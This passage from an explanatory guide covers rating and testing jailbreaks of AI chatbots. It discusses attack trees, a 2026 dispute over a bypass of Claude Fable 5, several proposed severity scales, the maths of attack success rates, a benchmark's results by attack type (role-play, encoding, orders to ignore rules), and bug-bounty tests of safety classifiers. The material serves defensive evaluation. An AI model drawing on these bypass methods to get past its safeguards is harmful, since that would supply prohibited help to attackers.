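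The list therefore needs another column for the permissions the assistant has at that moment. Ordinary software can enforce these permissions, so stopping a harmful action often no longer depends on a classifier. A server that requires the user to confirm every payment will stop an unauthorised one whether the cause was role-play, a hidden instruction or a misunderstanding. Confirmation is much less effective against a user who wants the harmful action, since he will confirm it.

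### An attack tree with invented costs

The failure list treats each mechanism separately, but an attacker may have to defeat several safeguards or may have a choice of routes. An attack tree, a diagram that the security specialist Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999, shows how the steps fit together. The attacker's goal is at the top, and the branches below it are either alternative ways to reach the goal or steps that the attacker must complete together.

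Suppose an attacker wants prohibited help with a piece of malware, and the team estimates the attacker's effort in hours. All the figures are invented.

- Obtain the prohibited help (either route is enough): 3 hours
  - Use the example service (both steps are necessary): 30 hours
    - Get past the model's trained refusal: 20 hours
    - Get past the output classifier: 10 hours
  - Use a weaker model that has no restrictions: 3 hours

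Costs add up where the attacker needs every step, and where he has alternatives the cheapest one counts:

cost of the goal = min(20 + 10, 3) = 3 hours.

An attacker who is equally happy with either result will use the weaker model and save 27 hours. Strengthening the output classifier doesn't change that choice. If getting past it took 100 hours, the first route would take 120 hours, but the attacker could still reach the goal in three by using the weaker model.

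The example service's safeguards may still be useful, because the two routes may not lead to the same result. Suppose the weaker model's code doesn't run and the attacker needs another 40 hours to repair it. Getting working malware by the second route then takes 43 hours, so the fastest route is through the example service, at 30. In that case the safeguards matter a great deal, because each hour they add makes working malware take an hour longer to get, up to 43 hours.

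The weaker model is faster than the example service only if repairs take less than 27 hours. Repair time depends on the attacker's skill in the harmful field. An expert who can fix the code in five hours spends eight in total and has no reason to use the example service. A novice may be unable to fix it at all, in which case he can't reach his goal with the weaker model. The team should therefore state the goal precisely, including how good the help has to be, and calculate the tree separately for each attacker profile.

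Adding the 20 and 10 hours also assumes that the two safeguards are separate obstacles. One pretext might get past both, which would take less than 30 hours. Or a wording that gets past the classifier might no longer work on the model, so the attacker would have to start again. The estimate also applies only to the first person to get through. Once he publishes a wording that works for other requests, the example service becomes the quickest route, even for someone who would have settled for the weaker model.

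## Rating how serious a bypass is

A dispute between Anthropic and the US government in June 2026 also centred on whether an attacker could have got the same help from a weaker model. The government treated a bypass of Claude Fable 5 as a matter of national security, while Anthropic considered it minor. They had no common scale for comparing their judgements, but several groups have since proposed one.

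### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and released Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On 12 June, a government order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

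A report by Amazon researchers prompted the US government's order to suspend access. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, issued the same day as the order, objected that the letter gave no specifics and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and it had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The account of 30 June adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

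Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-source Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no capability unique to Mythos and involved only routine defensive work. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The Decoder notes that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often in everyday programming.

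The government's side is known mostly second-hand. CNAS reports that the administration described a jailbreak found by a "highly credible trusted partner", and that the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix it and disable access to the model. Amazon has added little. A spokesman quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* said that governments seek the company's advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

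Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the report and sided with Anthropic. She got the report from Anthropic, which she said was not paying her. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), she calls the government's response "way out of line" with what the researchers had written. Willison (2026) quotes the argument that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and that a model without this ability would be worse at fixing bugs. Techzine also judged the bypass minor at most in *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, while admitting it knew very little about the specifics.

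Others thought the safeguards had failed. Schneier on Security titled its piece *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026). Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 previously known bypasses worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Hall writes for 0DIN, which pays researchers for bypasses and so benefits when people worry about them. Even if the count is right, it doesn't show what those 11 bypasses would have let anyone do.

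The severity of Amazon's finding remains in dispute. Anthropic ran the comparison with other models itself, and compared only what was in the report. The comparison shows that other models could produce those results, but someone with more time might have taken the technique further. The exploit code is also hard to describe as "routine defensive work". Anthropic's use categories, published in July, put exploit development under high-risk dual use, which its classifiers should block. By Anthropic's own rules, a safeguard seems to have failed, even if nobody gained anything new. A useful rating has to assess whether a safeguard failed separately from what users gained.

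### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS), which it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale covers only bypasses that help with cyberattacks. A reviewer scores each bypass on four axes.

Capability gain is how much one successful bypass adds to what attackers can already do with vulnerability scanners, public collections of exploits, other models and similar resources. The top score, 4, is for output that matches a human expert's or greatly speeds up experts' work, and that would have severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output scores lower. If a bypass yields twenty supposed vulnerabilities and only two are real, the attacker still needs an expert to identify those two.

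Breadth is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack on which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0. Breadth matters because many attacks take several steps, and a broad technique is more likely to help with every step.

Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack. A technique that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low, and one that works on the first or second try scores high. Skill here means skill with language models. Expertise in the harmful field belongs under capability gain, so a bypass can be easy for anyone to use and still be useless to an expert.

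Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A technique that is already public gets the full score. A technique scores 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work, or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. The second condition is generous, because someone else could soon find the same wording even if the reporter tells no one.

The reviewer adds the four scores, and a table converts the total into a level: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Mitchell's example of CJS-4 is a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, and the example of CJS-0 is a sample database attack that appears in common tutorials.

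Two rules modify the sum. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. The reviewer may raise the resulting level but never lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single output that is dangerous on its own (such as a new critical flaw in widely used software), a weakness that will take a long time to repair, and a combination with other unrepaired bypasses that increases the overall risk.

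There is a loose mathematical reason for adding the scores. Suppose that each point on any axis multiplies the expected harm by the same factor *k*. Then adding points amounts to multiplying harms, because

kᵃ × kᵇ = kᵃ⁺ᵇ.

If each point multiplies the harm by 3, an invented factor, scores of 2 and 3 multiply it by 3² × 3³ = 3⁵ = 243. A score of 0 leaves the harm unchanged. That is reasonable for breadth, since a bypass that works on only one vulnerability can still do damage, but it would be wrong for capability gain, because help that attackers already have adds no harm however many of them can get it. Adding the scores can't account for this, so the scale needs a separate rule for zero capability gain.

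Adding the scores also hides differences. A bypass with scores of 1, 1, 3 and 3 has the same total as one with 4, 2, 1 and 1. The first gives a small advantage that almost anyone can get today, while the second gives a large one that few people know how to get. Publishing the second by accident would do far more damage. A team should therefore record all four scores along with the level.

Based on Anthropic's test results, Amazon's finding would score zero for capability gain and be rated CJS-0. An official who thought it was serious would have had to name something the technique produced that other models could not. Both sides could have tested that claim, so it would have been more useful to argue about in June than whether the bypass was "narrow".

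### How the same bypass changes level

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in log4j, a logging component widely used in Java programs. According to the paper *Log4shell*, people discovered in December 2021 that specially written text could make log4j contact an outside server and run whatever code that server supplied.

In two of Anthropic's hypothetical examples, someone bypasses a model's safeguards in December 2021 and gets it to find Log4Shell, which no other tool could find at the time. Capability gain is therefore high, and the flaw would also be a good candidate for raising the level because it was new, critical and present in widely used software. In the third example, someone uses a bypass to get a present-day model to find Log4Shell. The model does the same thing as before, but every scanner now detects the flaw, so capability gain is zero and the finding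 is CJS-0.

Those alternatives can change within months. In February 2026, Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* warned that an advanced capability today may be commonplace later. By autumn, Anthropic had tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that anyone can download. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits for the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos. After Anthropic removed its safeguards, the model refused only 6 per cent of harmful requests. Running GLM-5.3 takes a lot of computing power, and Anthropic competes with Zhipu AI and has been campaigning for regulation. But if its figures are roughly right, a bypass that unlocked exploit writing in Fable 5 would have scored much higher for capability gain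 in June than in October.

A falling score therefore doesn't mean that anyone is safer. When a capable model without effective safeguards appears, bypasses of every other model become less serious on this scale, even though attackers as a group have gained. Developers may also be tempted to excuse their own failures by pointing to a rival's. The fairest comparison is with what other models provide when asked plainly. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic claimed to meet this standard, saying that the other models had found the vulnerabilities without a bypass.

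Suppose a tester of the example service presents a request as coursework and gets the assistant to write a program that collects the passwords saved on a computer. The case and all its scores are invented.

She first gives the plain request to two free models. If either returned a working program, capability gain would be zero and the finding would be CJS-0, even if her wording were already on a forum. But both models' programs fail on current computers, while the example service's program works. She scores capability gain as 1 because an expert could have written the program in an afternoon, so it helps only novices. The same wording also produces two other kinds of malware, so breadth is 2. It works on the second try without editing, so ease of weaponization is 3. She needed two weeks to find the wording and has told only the operator, so discoverability is 0. The total is 1 + 2 + 3 + 0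 = 6.

A month later, a hobbyist posts the same wording. Discoverability rises to its full score, which raises the total, though the model hasn't changed. Two months after that, a new free model writes the program for anyone who asks, and a fresh assessment gives CJS-0. (The rule against lowering a level presumably applies within one assessment, since the third Log4Shell example would otherwise make no sense.) The tester should therefore date each assessment and name the models she compared.

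### A newer version and a rival scheme

Anthropic's draft already has a successor in version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, released by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the framework aims to provide a common way to measure attempts to get past models' cybersecurity safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime.

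The four axes are nearly the same, but each now runs from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope together make up "severity", and ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up "likelihood". This grouping helps when bypasses have equal totals, because a reader can see whether each one is dangerous or merely easy to get. Scope reaches 3 only if the technique works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated categories of attack. Capability gain still limits the final rating. The Forum explains that ordinary measures, such as the platform's policies and existing security ratings, should deal with a bypass rated zero, though it can still be harmful.

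The top score for capability gain has changed more. In Anthropic's draft, it depended on whether the output would help an expert. In the Forum's version, as Tom's Hardware describes it, a 3 means that the model performs about as well as it would without safeguards. The two standards can differ for a weak model, because a bypass may restore everything the model can do without giving an attacker anything they couldn't get from other tools.

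CNAS has proposed a different set of axes for the US government to use. Universality is how widely the bypass works, from a single prompt to many prompts in one domain to many across several domains. Depth is whether it works for a single reply, a longer conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself. Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting content is, including whether people could already get it. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

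| What the reviewer considers | Anthropic's draft | Forum's version 1.0 | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help beyond existing tools | Capability gain; zero ends the scoring | Capability gain; limits the final rating | Part of unlocks |
| Range of tasks | Breadth, within cyberattacks | Scope, within cyberattacks | Universality, across all domains |
| Length of the task | No separate axis | No separate axis | Depth |
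| Effort to use the technique | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | Part of diffusion |
| Effort to obtain it | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Part of diffusion |
| Result | A total, then one of five levels | A rating from low to critical | A judgement on each axis, with no total |

A prompt that anyone can find online might get a model to answer almost any prohibited question, but only with material that free models also provide. Anthropic's draft would rate this CJS-0. CNAS would rate it near the top for universality and diffusion and near the bottom for unlocks, so an official would still have reason to look into it. Anthropic's rating is better for deciding what to fix immediately. But the operator of the example service rents its model, and the developer may replace that model with a stronger one. The same prompt could then unlock material that free models don't provide.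 The team should keep broad CJS-0 findings on file and retest them after every model change.

The two schemes would also give different ratings to a bypass that helps with only one kind of attack but keeps working while the model pursues that attack for hours. It scores low for breadth in Anthropic's draft and high for depth in CNAS's scheme. Anthropic's draft would raise its score somewhat under ease of weaponization, since the model does more of the work. An attacker can increase a bypass's depth without any new idea. CNAS cites Anthropic's documentation of Fable 5, which records that the UK AI Security Institute found a bypass for single replies and then extended it to long tasks within days. Depth matters little for an assistant that can only search the web, but it would matter a great deal if the operator let the assistant run programs.

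### When the information is available elsewhere

People often respond to a bypass by pointing out that the answer is on the internet anyway. The zero rule makes this point part of the rating.

The claim can be sound when it is about one output and one attacker. It held in the attack tree for an attacker who was satisfied with the weaker model's code, and in Anthropic's tests of Amazon's finding.

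The claim is weaker when the information is public but using it takes skill. Most techniques for moving through a company's network after a break-in appear in public reference works. Yet IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reports that less skilled attackers now get AI to carry out such steps for them. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Between the first and second halves of the period, the share Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 per cent.

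These figures cover only people whom Anthropic caught, and Anthropic assigned the risk ratings. The figures also lack a comparison group. Someone who used Claude to write malware might have been able to write it with another tool, so the records show what attackers used AI for but not how much it helped them.

A randomised trial can measure that difference. Hong and colleagues reported one in February 2026, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that together resembled constructing a virus. One group could use language models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. The core tasks were completed by 5.2 per cent of the group with models (about four people) and 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group (about five). The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but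 none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

For novices with those models, the trial gives the "available elsewhere" argument some support, because people with only the internet got about as far through the whole sequence as people who also had a model. But the interval includes effects ranging from a moderate reduction in success to more than a doubling, and so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The trial also tested laboratory work, where much of the difficulty is manual skill. Malware doesn't require that skill, because a program that the model writes correctly is ready to run.

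The trial also did not include experts or current models. In June 2026 Anthropic judged, in its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" in chemical and biological weapons work, but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel weapons of this kind. A developer's assessment is weaker evidence than a trial, although a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate such a danger in its own product. Fable 5 is built on the same model, so a bypass that removed all its safeguards in this area could in principle provide the same help. Anthropic's assessment is compatible with the trial's result, because a novice may be unable to use advice that saves a trained team months.

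For some harms on the failure list, severity does not depend on whether the user could have got the same help elsewhere. A person in a suicidal crisis can find information about methods in a library, but not the encouragement that a chatbot might add. Comparing the chatbot with "existing tools" would give a low score to one of the worst failures the service could have. Anyone can write a threatening letter without a chatbot, but one written with a chatbot's help is just as frightening to the recipient.

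Anyone who argues for a rating of zero because "it's on the internet" should therefore have to name the alternative, try it, and show that the attacker in question could use the result.

### Objections to scoring

Both scoring schemes come from the companies whose models people are bypassing. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares this to software vendors maintaining the ratings of their own vulnerabilities, and Techzine complains that Anthropic is trying to write rules for the whole industry. The Forum's version answers Techzine's complaint but doesn't make the ratings independent, because the Forum's members are developers too. The rule against lowering a level doesn't help much either, because a developer that wants a low level can choose low scores on the four axes, especially a zero for capability gain.

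Resilient Cyber would rather see the work move to a neutral body such as OWASP, which is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System. Resilient Cyber's author is, as he discloses, a founding member of that project, along with representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Outsiders also have interests. 0DIN buys bypasses, and its *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score from 0 to 10 based on how many models and vendors a bypass affects, how many subjects it works on and how dangerous the output is. The score leaves out what attackers could already do, so 0DIN will tend to rate the bypasses it buys as more serious than Anthropic would. The best remedy is for someone else to repeat the measurement. CNAS proposes that two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported bypass and test it on other companies'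 models. This would have settled much of the argument about Amazon's report.

Resilient Cyber also objects that a score for a technique doesn't reflect where the technique is used, even though the same bypass can do far more damage when a chatbot has tools.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws in conventional software from 0 to 10, offers a partial answer. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) separates "base" properties, which are the same everywhere, from "threat" properties, which change over time, and "environmental" properties, which are specific to one user's systems. If nobody fills in the last two groups, the score is based on the worst case for both. An operator can treat the developer's rating of a bypass as the base and then account for what its own assistant can reach. Resilient Cyber expects most organisations to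 skip this step, as they did with CVSS. The step takes minutes for a chatbot with few tools, because the failure list already records the assistant's permissions.

The most damaging objection is CVSS's own history. For years, companies and the US government used its base scores to decide what to repair first. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that going by severity alone was no better than choosing vulnerabilities at random. Many severe flaws are out of attackers' reach or attract no attackers. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has since replaced its CVSS-based deadlines with Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which leads to a decision instead of a number. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will use a given flaw in the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, the third version of EPSS let organisations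 cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work.

The new schemes for bypasses avoid part of this mistake, because two of their four axes concern how likely an attack is. But reviewers score those axes by judgement, whereas EPSS is trained on records of actual attacks. No comparable public record of bypasses exists, but the operator of the example service can search its own logs for a reported wording. If forty accounts used that wording last week, that should count for more than any reviewer's guess about discoverability.

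### Severity ratings for the example service

The published scales apply only to cyberattacks, so the example service's team can use the four axes for malware but needs another basis for rating the other failures on its list. The findings and ratings in the table are invented.

| Finding | What the team considers | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Password-collecting program, from a wording that only the tester knows | The four scores above; helps novices only | Medium |
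| Fraudulent bank message, from a wording on a public forum | Little gain for one message, but thousands of recipients; signs of use in the logs | High |
| Encouragement of suicide after weeks of conversation | Permanent harm to the user; availability elsewhere does not count | Critical, even for a single case |
| Crude jokes that the standing instructions forbid | Nobody is harmed beyond mild embarrassment to the operator | Low |

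The team should agree on the middle column before the first report arrives, as with the use list, so that a frightening screenshot doesn't influence its choice of grounds.

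## Testing how much effort a bypass takes

The team's test record describes how hard a bypass is to get, while severity ratings cover what someone could do with it. Researchers mainly measure this difficulty by sending a fixed set of known attacks to a model and counting the successes, or by asking skilled people to attack it and recording how long they need.

### Attack success rates and repeated attempts

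The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce a prohibited response:

attack success rate = prohibited responses ÷ attack attempts.

Suppose testers send 2,000 attacks to the example service and get two prohibited answers (invented figures). The rate is 0.001, which sounds safe, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

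1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting past a refusal, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The chance reaches 50 per cent after 693 attempts and 95 per cent after 2,995. A script using a few free accounts could send that many messages in a day.

The rate is also an average over whichever attacks the testers chose, so it doesn't describe a determined attacker, who drops what fails and keeps what succeeds. Suppose the testers try ten known wordings equally often. If nine never work and one works half the time, the rate is 5 per cent, but anyone who finds the working wording on a forum will need only about two tries.

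The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but they often aren't. For example, every attempt on an erratic chatbot might have a one-in-1,000 chance of working, while on a consistent chatbot one prompt in 1,000 always works and the rest never do. Both have a success rate of 0.001. Someone who picks a prompt at random and sends it 1,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of success against the erratic chatbot and a 0.1 per cent chance against the consistent one. Testers can only tell the two apart by sending each prompt several times. Xu and colleagues criticise evaluations that report the success rate alone, partly because an attack can have a high rate and still fail to reproduce.

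Attackers who learn from refusals do better than the formula predicts. If the first attempt has a 0.001 chance of success and each failure makes the next attempt 1 per cent more likely to succeed than the last, the attacker reaches an even chance of at least one success after 208 attempts instead of 693. Programs can also learn from refusals. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published an automated technique that it says "generates universal jailbreaks against the best defended systems". According to CNAS, the technique needs only the responses that any outsider can see.

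### The MLCommons benchmark

Maple and colleagues used a fixed set of attacks for the MLCommons benchmark to test eight systems with public parameters, from small models such as Google's Gemma 3N to large ones such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each system received 264 plainly worded harmful requests, called seed prompts, with 24 for each of eleven hazards. It then received versions of these prompts rewritten with known bypass techniques. The researchers implemented twelve attacks but counted eleven, because their automated judge could not assess the other one properly.

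The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08 per cent for the plain requests to 18.65 per cent under attack. The benchmark's main measure, the resilience gap, is the fall in the share of safe responses:

resilience gap = 88.92 − 81.35 = 7.57 percentage points.

The gap varies a great deal between hazards.

| Hazard | Resilience gap (points) | Unsafe when asked plainly (%) | Unsafe under attack (%) |
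|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 15.11 | 1.56 | 16.67 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 14.20 | 3.65 | 17.85 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 9.57 | 5.21 | 14.78 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 1.99 | 14.06 | 16.05 |
| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31 | 17.67 |
| All eleven hazards | 7.57 | 11.08 | 18.65 |

Refusals fell most for the kinds of request the systems had refused most reliably, because those started with the most refusals. A small gap is therefore not reassuring by itself. The gap for self-harm is only two points because the systems already gave unsafe answers to one plain request in seven. The plain rates are based on few answers. With 24 requests and eight systems, the 1.56 per cent rate for violent crimes is three unsafe answers out of 192. The requests are also not a random sample, because the researchers kept only those that drew unsafe answers from at least two of twelve systems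 in a preliminary screening.

The kind of attack mattered even more than the hazard. Role-play and templates produced unsafe responses 35.7 per cent of the time, and requests for an answer in a structured format 32.8 per cent. Encoding tricks, direct orders to ignore the rules and small changes to the text each worked between 12.0 and 14.9 per cent of the time. An attacker can also try all eleven attacks on one request. If each succeeded independently at the average rate of 18.65 per cent, the attacker would get an unsafe answer about 90 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8135¹¹). The true figure is probably lower, because attacks tend to fail on the same requests, but it must be well above the average for a single attack.

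Three of the large systems, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than when asked plainly. Maple and colleagues offer three possible explanations but cannot yet choose between them. A system may have misinterpreted the rewritten request and given a harmless answer. It may have detected the form of a known bypass and refused regardless of the content. Or the judge may have misinterpreted a disguised answer and marked it safe. Only a system that detects attacks is actually safer, and it could also refuse harmless requests written in the same form. A team can check for this by applying the same attacks to harmless questions, such as one about bread recipes. If the chatbot refuses to answer, it is reacting to the form of the request.

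The three systems with 31 billion parameters or fewer had a mean gap of about 21 points. Maple and colleagues call this result preliminary. One of the three, Qwen 2.5 7B, had helped generate one of the attacks, which may have made it look weaker than it is.

The benchmark sends only single messages, without tools or images. Cisco's researchers tested longer conversations. Drawing on the Wall Street Journal, Constantin (2026) reports in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that they got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. No model resisted completely. The highest success rate was 88 per cent, which doesn't describe the typical model. The rate also doesn't show what the information was. It could have been anything from textbook history to laboratory instructions. Subtracting 18.65 from 88 wouldn't show how much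 the extra turns helped, because the models, requests and criteria all differed. Still, refusing a single blunt request is much easier than passing Cisco's test.

### Errors by automated judges

Benchmarks produce far more answers than people can read, so another language model usually judges which attacks succeeded. Maple and colleagues compared their judge, a group of language models working in stages, with human labels. It labelled 16.4 per cent of the unsafe answers as safe and 37.9 per cent of the safe ones as unsafe. They had tuned it to miss few unsafe answers, which produces more false alarms.

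These error rates don't fit the benchmark's own results. A judge that flags 37.9 per cent of safe answers would report an unsafe rate of at least 37.9 per cent, even for a chatbot that gave only safe answers, but the benchmark reports 18.65 per cent. The judge must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe answers across the benchmark than in the labelled sample, probably because the sample contained more confusing answers and fewer plain refusals. Readers therefore can't use the published error rates to calculate the true unsafe rate. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise, though they consider the judge stable enough to compare systems.

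Judges can also distort the resilience gap, because answers to attacks are harder to assess than answers to plain requests. If a judge wrongly flagged 3 per cent of safe answers to plain requests and 10 per cent of safe answers under attack (invented rates), the measured gap would be about seven points even if the chatbot's behaviour hadn't changed.

Some of the human labels may also be wrong. Nine reviewers labelled the same 40 answers and agreed closely on which were unsafe, with a reliability score of 0.88, but a single reviewer labelled the other 819.

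*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) at first used a much cruder judge. It tested seven small open models and counted an attack as successful if the answer had at least 50 characters and contained none of a list of refusal phrases. The list had only straight apostrophes, so a refusal with a curly apostrophe in "can’t" was counted as a success. At least 80 of the 472 recorded successes were refusals of this kind, 49 of them from Llama 3.1 8B. That model appeared far easier to bypass than the older Llama 3 8B, with attack success rates of 40.8 and 16.8 per cent. When a language model judged the same answers, the rates were nearly equal, at 18.4 and 17.2 per cent.

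The definition of success made an even larger difference. The language-model judge separated answers with usable harmful content from those with only partial harmful content, which had heavy caveats or missing details. Attacks succeeded 29.1 per cent of the time if both kinds counted, but only 2.6 per cent if the content had to be usable. Niloy and Rahaman chose the broader definition after seeing the results, and they call their main figures provisional because they have not yet checked this judge against human labels.

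Disguised wording was the most successful family of attacks in Niloy and Rahaman's test, at 62.3 per cent, although only 7.1 per cent of those answers were usable. The closest category in the MLCommons benchmark, encoding tricks, was among the least successful. A team that read only one of these papers might fix the wrong weaknesses first.

Claims of a bypass need checking too. SecurityWeek reports that a researcher claimed to have bypassed Claude Fable 5. Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of them, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. But the researcher could have got past a refusal without obtaining anything dangerous, so the two sides needed to agree on what counted as success before they could settle the dispute.

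### Hours until a universal bypass

Anthropic's tests of its classifiers used a stricter criterion. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme that paid outsiders up to $35,000 for a technique that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted only if it covered at least half as many key points from a checklist as an answer from a model without safeguards. A technique that succeeded on more than five questions was a "high-risk vulnerability", and one that succeeded on all eight was universal.

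Requiring detail makes sense because bypasses can make a model less capable, so an answer can look like a success and be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues tested two bypasses on Claude Opus 4 with difficult science questions. The model normally answered 74.2 per cent correctly, but only 32.3 per cent under one bypass and 49 per cent under the other.

They tested four versions of the safeguards.

| Version of the safeguards | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Universal bypasses |
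|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 |
| Two such classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | None by paid participants; some by other experts |
| Final version, which also reads the model's activations | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | None |

The last row is the January 2026 result mentioned earlier. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the test, and one of them found the only high-risk vulnerability after 30 hours. The final version refused only 0.05 per cent of requests on live traffic, so it didn't achieve this result by refusing requests indiscriminately.

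The result is encouraging, but the numbers in the second-to-last column are too small to prove a steady improvement. If the final version had been exactly as weak as the one with separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of producing one or none. If it had been as weak as the version with two classifiers in sequence, that chance would have been almost half. These calculations treat attempts as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

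The finding of no universal bypass has a similar limit. When *n* independent trials produce no success, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95 per cent confidence). If every participant's hour were equally productive, 1,736 hours without success would be compatible with one universal bypass every 580 hours. The result also depends heavily on who is testing. Paid participants found no universal bypass for the version with two classifiers in sequence either, but expert testers outside the programme found several, with substantial effort and automated tools.

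According to CNAS, specialists at AISI found a universal bypass for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. The Decoder reports that the bypass worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. AISI tested a version representative of the one OpenAI planned to launch. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final configuration because the version it received had a fault. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the version AISI tested, and the public version may have been harder to bypass.

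AISI's bypass for single replies from Fable 5, mentioned earlier, took only hours to develop, according to CNAS's summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

It is tempting to put six hours beside 1,736 and conclude that Anthropic's classifiers were nearly 300 times harder to defeat. The figures don't support that, for several reasons:

- The 1,736 hours are a total for many people, most of whom found nothing. AISI's six hours are the time one team needed to succeed. The nearest equivalent in Anthropic's test is the 30 hours behind its high-risk vulnerability, which wasn't universal.
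- Anthropic's participants were members of the public working for a reward. AISI's testers do this professionally and have their own automated tools.
- The subjects differed. Anthropic's classifiers guarded against questions about weapons of mass destruction, which few people have a legitimate reason to ask in detail. Cyber requests from attackers and defenders look much alike, so a classifier that permits defensive work is probably easier to fool.
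- "Universal" meant eight questions at half the normal detail in one test and every request on OpenAI's list in the other.

A later result is even harder to compare. In the September 2026 documentation for Fable 5.1, Anthropic states that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" bypass. This finding doesn't rule out less severe bypasses, and it doesn't include a figure in hours. According to the same document, the closely related Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the system prompt on Anthropic's own website. Operators who write different instructions can't assume the same results.

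### Whether tests use the attacks that matter

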